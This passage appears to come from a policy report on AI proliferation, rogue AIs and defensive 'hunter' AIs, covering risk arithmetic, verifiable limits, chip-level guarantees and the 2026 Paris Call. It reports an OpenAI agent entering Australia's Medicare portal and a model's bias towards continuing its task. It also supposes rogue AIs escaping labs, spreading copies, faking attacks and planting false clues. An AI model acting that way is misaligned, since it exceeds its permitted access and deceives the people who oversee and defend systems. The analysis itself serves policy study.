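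Existing chip controls already have this problem. Toner told Wiblin in an interview that there was "very little agreement on what the goal of these export controls is". Beijing sees a control meant to stop terrorists from building a large cluster differently from one meant to hold China back, even if both cover the same chips. American leaders had similar difficulty persuading Russia that their interceptors were only for North Korea.

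Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about power inside a country. They argue that to keep non-proliferation working for long, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. They note that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later relented, and encryption now protects online banking. The June order suggests their worry is reasonable, because the government withdrew two commercial models without a new law.

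Concentrating access can also weaken defence. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few closed laboratories. Z.ai had a commercial interest in this argument because it was launching such a tool. But a hospital that can't get the best model has to rely on someone who can, and Project Glasswing reached only a limited number of organisations.

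Strict controls may be hard to pass in any case. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to judge 11 types of measure. The experts rated government restrictions on who may do what among the least promising, and rewards for finding and disclosing risks among the most promising. They answered in early 2025, before the incidents and the export order of 2026, and some might answer differently now.

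### Twenty developers or five

A simple sum can compare fewer developers with better defences. The expected number of rogue AIs that nobody stops each year is:

number of developers × yearly chance that each produces a rogue AI × share that the defence misses

Suppose there are 20 developers, each with a 2 percent chance per year of producing a rogue AI, and the defence stops half of those AIs. The number of developers is realistic, since *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven capable Chinese developers and there are at least a dozen American ones. The other figures are invented.

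| Strategy | Developers | Yearly chance for each | Share missed | Unstopped cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 2% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Fewer developers | 5 | 2% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Better defence | 20 | 2% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Better defence that doubles the risk through racing | 20 | 4% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Fewer developers and better defence | 5 | 2% | 10% | 0.01 |

With neither strategy, an unstopped rogue AI would appear about once every five years. Cutting the number of developers to five would reduce that to once every 20 years, and a defence that stopped 90 percent of rogue AIs would reduce it to once every 25. This defence would therefore be slightly safer than limiting developers, unless building it sped up the race enough to raise each developer's yearly chance of producing a rogue AI from 2 percent to more than 2.5 percent.

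Non-proliferation can fail in a similar way. If the five remaining developers competed so hard that each had an 8 percent chance of producing a rogue AI, the total would be back at 0.2. They might also take over the work of the other 15 and run four times as many models each. In that case, if the danger depends on the amount of AI running rather than the number of companies running it, closing companies would achieve nothing.

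Reducing the number of developers from 20 to five would also require Chinese cooperation. If the United States cut its dozen developers to three on its own and the seven Chinese developers continued, about ten would remain and the total would be 0.1.

This calculation leaves out the possibility that a defender goes rogue. Suppose each of the 20 developers runs an AI defender that has a 0.5 percent chance of going rogue each year, and that nothing can stop a defender that does. That would add 0.1 cases a year, raising the total for the better defence from 0.04 to 0.14 and making it much worse than having five developers. Hardening adds no such risk, so a 90 percent effective defence made mostly of patches and locked-down machines is worth more than an equally effective one made of AIs that hunt rogue AIs.

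It also ignores shared failures. Suppose five developers use the same flawed training method, and once every 50 years their models all go rogue together. The average before any defence is still 0.1 rogue AIs a year, the same as if the failures were unrelated. But a defence that can stop one rogue AI half the time might be overwhelmed by five at once. More developers might use a wider variety of methods, in which case a flaw would affect fewer of them, though today's companies already work in similar ways.

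The sum also leaves out people who deliberately misuse a model they have downloaded. If 10,000 groups could run such a model and each had a 0.001 percent yearly chance of setting it loose, they would add another 0.1 cases a year before accounting for any defence. Non-proliferation has its clearest advantage here, provided that it starts before the weights are public. Finally, the sum counts every case as equally bad and leaves out war. A rogue AI from one of five powerful laboratories might do more damage than one from a small company, and a government that used sabotage to enforce a limit of five laboratories might start a conflict that killed more people than the rogue AI would have.

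### What a delay is worth

Even a short delay in attackers' access to a dangerous model can help if people use the time to fix vulnerabilities. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a country's most important software, and programmers can fix 150 of them a month. If attackers get an equally capable model after three months, they will find 550 flaws still open. After six months, they will find only 100. Programmers who worked twice as fast would get down to 100 in three months. If nobody fixed anything, attackers would find all 1,000 whenever they got the model.

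The same reasoning applies to the number of developers. Suppose five developers have dangerous AI today, and 15 more will get it either now or in two years. Each has the same 2 percent yearly chance of producing a rogue AI. The defence stops half of them at first, and a determined effort would raise that to 90 percent after two years. Over ten years, the expected number of unstopped cases would be:

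| | No effort to improve the defence | Defence improves after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI spreads now | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| Dangerous AI spreads in two years | 1.7 | 0.42 |

The delay prevents 0.3 cases in either column. Improving the defence prevents about 1.3, so most of the benefit comes from what people do with the time. Doing both is better still, but the figures in the right-hand column would double if the effort led to racing that doubled the risk.

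A two-year delay is optimistic by the standards of 2026. A six-month delay, which is closer to the measured lags, would lower the 0.72 only to about 0.65. It might do more if it came at the right moment, for example just before power companies finished replacing vulnerable equipment. But if an AI escapes from the leading laboratory, there may be no delay, because the laboratory's newest model could be loose before any outside defender had tested its systems against it.

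## Can AI defences be designed or shared without alarming rivals?

Limits on who has dangerous AI may delay its spread by only months, so governments will probably also want defences that their rivals will tolerate. They could restrict what a defensive AI can do, make their own systems harder to attack, share the defences or sign agreements about them. These remedies suit software patches, which alarm few people anyway, but they are much less suited to an AI that breaks into computers to hunt rogue AI, because a rival would struggle to check any promise about it.

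### Weapons that can only defend

In the 1980s, Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, described "active shields", weapon systems with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use for attack. He argued that defence had traditionally needed weapons that were also useful for attack. A machine that could sense its circumstances before acting might not have this dual use. For example, a drone that could fire only after someone had attacked its owner would be no use for starting a war.

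Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They think active shields might help under three conditions:

- Rivals can verify that the weapon has the limits, that its owner can't remove them and that the owner isn't building replacements without them.
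- Restricted weapons make up a large enough share of the arsenal. A country with 100 restricted drones and 1,000 ordinary ones can still attack with the ordinary ones.
- Neither side can easily deceive the weapon about whether an attack has happened.

Permissive action links, the locks that stop people from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation, are a partial precedent. They guard against a disobedient officer but don't restrain the government, which has the codes.

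A hunter AI would have trouble meeting these conditions. Its share of the arsenal would mean little, because one unrestricted copy could become 1,000 overnight. A rival would therefore want proof that none existed. Training the hunter to refuse to carry out attacks wouldn't be enough, since anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo that training. The limit would have to be in something the owner couldn't easily change, such as the chips the hunter runs on.

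But an imperfect limit could still help. Chinese officials already have to assume that American intelligence agencies can break into Chinese networks, so they might tolerate a restricted hunter if it added little to that threat.

### Checking a border or recognising an attack

Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be easier to build than a ban on striking first. They imagine a long-range missile that disables itself if it enters an adversary's airspace. The missile would only have to compare its position with a mapped boundary. Under a ban on striking first, it would have to recognise an attack, and might also have to work out who was responsible and whether the attack was serious enough to justify a response.

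The incidents of 2026 show how hard that judgement would be. Australia needed OpenAI to tell it who had entered its Medicare portal. A hunter that shared Claude Mythos 5's bias towards whatever let it continue its task might conclude too quickly that its country was under attack.

Governments would also have reasons to cheat. A hunter's owner might fake an attack to unlock it, while an enemy might disguise a real attack to keep it locked. When negotiating the conditions for unlocking, each side would favour ones that it secretly knew how to fake. A rogue AI could also fake or disguise attacks, and might plant clues that sent an American hunter after a Chinese company.

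A border is a simple limit for a missile but a more complicated one for software:

| Condition for acting | How the system could check | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The hunter's own chip is inside the country | Time signals between the chip and computers at known locations | Copy the chip's secret key to another machine |
| The target computer is inside the country | Look up its internet address and owner | Disguise a foreign computer as a domestic one |
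| Another country has attacked | Analyse records, identify the attacker and judge how serious the attack was | Plant false clues or remove real ones |

The chip's location is the easiest of these to check, but it doesn't limit where the hunter can act, because a hunter running in Virginia can enter a server in Shanghai. It might be better to let the hunter work only on computers whose owners have given it a digital key, but a rogue AI could then move to computers whose owners have refused.

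Confining a hunter AI to one country also limits what it can achieve. If a rogue AI had 1,000 copies, 300 of them outside the United States, a hunter confined to the United States could delete at most 700, and the others might spread back. A country that restricts its own defensive AIs in this way therefore needs other countries to have effective ones.

### How much reassurance is enough?

Rivals would worry about future American governments as well as the current one. Patell and Guest give two reasons promises made today might fail. A penalty for breaking them that looks large now could be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Leaders' intentions can also change, especially when dominance becomes possible.

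In one model, a rival compares the harm of fighting now with the harm it expects if it waits. Suppose Chinese leaders rate the harm of a war at 20 and the harm of American domination at 100. If they were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, they would prefer war if they thought the chance of America using it against them was above 20 percent. No American promise of restraint is likely to bring their estimate down to that level.

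Uncertainty makes the task easier. Suppose the leaders see a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so. If they also thought the United States was 90 percent likely to use the advantage against them, their expected harm from waiting would be 22.5, and they would prefer war. Restrictions that lowered that likelihood to 70 percent would reduce the expected harm to 17.5. The leaders would still distrust the United States, but they would no longer choose war. The same restrictions would be useless if a powerful new hunter convinced them that American dominance was certain.

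Patell and Guest suggest several modest measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that describes how they want it to behave. A hunter's specification might include a rule against entering foreign networks without permission. The rule would be more convincing if officials had to follow a public process to change it.

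A government could not show good faith just by spending money. An aggressive government that planned to exploit its future dominance would gain even more from avoiding a war in the meantime, so it would be willing to pay as much as a peaceful one.

A government could instead back its promises with something valuable that it would lose if it broke them. For example, the United States might keep many of its AI chips in another country, where the host could seize or destroy them, and use them remotely. But the United States would have to value the chips more than the dominance it could gain by breaking its promises, and if it were powerful enough, it might take them back.

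A more drastic option is an automatic switch that would cut power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. This would be a poor choice for an AI defender, because a rogue AI that could fake evidence of a first strike could turn the defender off.

### Would hardened AI projects reassure a rival?

Researchers at RAND have proposed making AI projects and society more resilient, so that neither side gains much by attacking. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither country would fully trust the promise, he also wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI facilities.

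Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, AGI Rideout, also includes resilience, but adds capabilities to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. China might find these capabilities less reassuring than resilience, because a system that defeats its newest weapons could also make China easier to attack.

Mazarr compares resilience to the secure second-strike forces of the Cold War. He thinks peace depended then on neither superpower being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would keep today's rivals constantly ready to attack. He also doubts that either rival could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons.

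Unlike a missile in a silo, an AI project that survives an attack can keep improving, and a rival may fear that improvement most. The United States can also retaliate without its AI projects, because it has nuclear missiles on submarines.

Whether hardening would alarm China depends partly on how quickly AI improves. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. If he is right, Chinese leaders would lose little by giving up the option of sabotage. The three-month gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best public closed models fits his view, but it doesn't account for models that companies keep private. But if one project could pull far ahead within months, hardening would take away a rival's last chance to stop it.

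Concealment makes the problem worse. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI projects while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same, both governments would know less and might assume the worst. Missile submarines were less of a problem because each superpower could count the other's in shipyards and ports without knowing where they were on patrol. Countries could similarly declare how many AI chips they had without giving every location, but a rival would still want to know how the chips were being used.

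A government might therefore separate its facilities, heavily protecting the data centres that run banks and hospitals while letting foreign inspectors into those that train frontier models. Companies would dislike this because they could no longer freely move chips between the two kinds of work. The training centres would also be easier for a rogue AI or a terrorist to attack.

Resilience measures outside AI projects should alarm rivals less. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted better infrastructure, faster analysis of cyberattacks and a detailed response plan in place before any crisis. A rival might still notice the competitive benefits. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that even modest advantages in resilience could grow into decisive ones if AI accidents become common. But a tougher American power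 grid would not make China easier to attack, and China could copy it.

### Reagan's offer

Ronald Reagan thought he could remove Soviet fears of his missile shield by sharing it. In July 1986, he proposed a treaty under which either country would have to offer a plan for sharing the benefits and abolishing ballistic missiles before it could deploy a shield after 1991. He repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik that October.

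Gorbachev said he could not take Reagan's offer to share SDI seriously. He said the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or milking machines with the Soviet Union, and that sharing SDI would be a second American revolution. Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought its benefits wouldn't be shared.

Reagan may well have meant his offer to share the missile shield with the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt it. The shield did not exist, and Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before anyone could finish it. A later president would have to hand over some of America's most secret technology, and military officials would object that the Soviets could study it to learn how to defeat the shield.

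An American offer to share a frontier AI defender with China would face similar disbelief. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies. American officials would also worry that Chinese engineers could turn a working defender into a weapon or find ways around it.

Patches are easier to share because a government can deliver them immediately instead of promising them for later. Chinese web hosts could receive urgent fixes at the same time as American ones. But each fix shows where the flaw is, so if a Chinese host received one 30 days before the public did, Chinese intelligence might have 30 days to exploit the flaw elsewhere. American intelligence has the same opportunity when American companies get early access, so a rule that both countries receive fixes at the same time might be fairer than one that trusts either country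 to have them first.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio proposes a network of independent nonprofit laboratories that would share their discoveries. An organisation would coordinate their work and might pool their computing power. Governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories' rules would forbid them from using AI to seek military or economic dominance. Bengio says the plan depends on avoiding excessive concentrations of power and single points of failure. If one laboratory created a rogue AI, or one member country became a dictatorship, the others would have AI of similar strength.

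The network would have clearer limits than Reagan's shield. Bengio wants it to work with a global body that includes countries outside the network. He expects it to share some of its safety methods with everyone, along with beneficial discoveries in fields such as medicine.

Excluded countries would still have reason to worry about a secret project with links to its members' security agencies. Chinese officials would have no way to check whether the laboratories obeyed the ban on seeking dominance. They might also share Bengio's worry that a democracy could change for the worse, and wonder what its new government would do with the network's AI.

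Having several laboratories reduces some of these dangers and increases others. Suppose there are five, each with a 10 percent chance that its government takes it over for military use within a decade. The chance that at least one government does so is 41 percent. Because the laboratories share their work, that government could get the methods of all five. The other four laboratories would be a counterweight, which might reassure their own countries but not necessarily China.

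As a compromise, the laboratories could let scientists from excluded countries inspect their rules, computing power and test results without revealing the defensive methods. The scientists could check whether a laboratory was building a far larger model than it had declared, but they could miss a hunter program small enough to be concealed among ordinary software.

### What would an agreement count?

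The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited objects that satellites could photograph, such as radars and launchers. An agreement on AI defenders that enter other people's networks would first have to define them. A definition that covered every AI able to break into a computer would include the best general-purpose models. If it covered only systems that their owners called defenders, a government could use the same software under another name.

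Limiting what the systems do would be more practical. Two countries could promise not to enter computers in each other's territory without permission, except under agreed emergency rules. Inspectors would need a list of the organisations allowed to operate hunters, including any private firms in America's programme against foreign criminal groups. They would also need to know which chips the hunters ran on and have a reliable record of every computer the hunters entered.

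Each country could look for violations on its own computers, which is an advantage over a treaty about weapons on foreign soil. But the 2026 incidents showed that victims don't always notice an intruder. It may also leave little evidence of who sent it. The records would be sensitive, because they'd show which security flaws the hunters used.

### Chips that can prove what they did

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a way for a country to prove a claim about its AI without revealing everything else. Manufacturers would put a second processor beside each advanced AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects or resists tampering. This processor could confirm how someone had used the chip or block certain uses. It might, for example, confirm that a data centre had trained no model above an agreed size.

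Rivals would have to trust the processor as well. The United States and China could design it together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, each could supply one processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. An international body would register chip factories and data centres, watch production and test some of the finished devices.

These tests would catch large violations much more reliably than small ones. If inspectors examined one in every 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1 percent chance if there were ten. Secretly training a frontier model would take many chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model. Someone could then run that model as a hunter on chips outside the system.

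If the processor only reported on a chip, a country could stop the reports at any moment, and others would have to respond. A processor that controlled the chip could enforce rules that the participating countries could change only together, so no country could suddenly abandon them. A country could still build new chips without the processor, but that would take time and give others warning, much as building a radar did.

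It would be harder to verify that a defender is used only for defence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries might one day train military AI to refuse offensive actions and use the hardware to prove it, but they call this one of their most speculative ideas. They note that a chip could not easily detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. A hunter poses the same problem, because it would break into a computer in much the same way to delete a rogue AI as to delete a rival's model.

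The hardware could make sharing more believable, however. A country could give a rival a model that ran privately on the rival's chips, with protections against copying its weights or removing its safeguards. The donor could not take the model back, so the recipient would not have to rely on future presidents to keep a promise, as Gorbachev would have. But the recipient would still have to trust that the model contained no hidden instructions to spy on it.

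Countries might disagree about what the hardware should guarantee. A leading country would prefer to promise not to threaten others, because it could then keep its advantage. A country falling behind might demand limits on the advantage itself while it still had the power to bargain. One option is to let each side switch off many of the other's AI chips, a less violent version of the sabotage in MAIM. This could be disastrous during an attack by a rogue AI if an alarmed rival, or the AI itself, switched off the defenders' chips.

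None of this technology is ready yet. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop, and advanced chips without the extra processor are already in use in data centres around the world.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron on November 9, 2026, addresses several of these problems. The list of signatories grew afterwards. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

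The developers that signed have committed to disclosing their models' abilities and known risks, and to building ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. These commitments could help in cases like the Medicare breach, where OpenAI's agent was running inside the company, but a shutdown switch would not stop a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

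Signatories of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) agree to publish evaluation results that aren't sensitive, in a standard format. They make a weaker commitment on incidents, recognising the value of sharing information about serious cases and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Dutch and Élysée versions list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. The declaration does not create an inspectorate or limit defenders that enter foreign networks.

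*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, the two countries that would probably be most alarmed by each other's AI defenders.

The United States and China could begin with a smaller agreement on warnings. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. A day's notice would be far too slow for a defensive AI pursuing a rogue one. Instead, each country could name a team to receive the other's evidence of a rogue AI at any hour and remove it from its own country's networks. Neither country's defensive AI would have to enter the other's networks, but the arrangement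 would fail if the team did not believe the evidence or could not remove the rogue AI fast enough.
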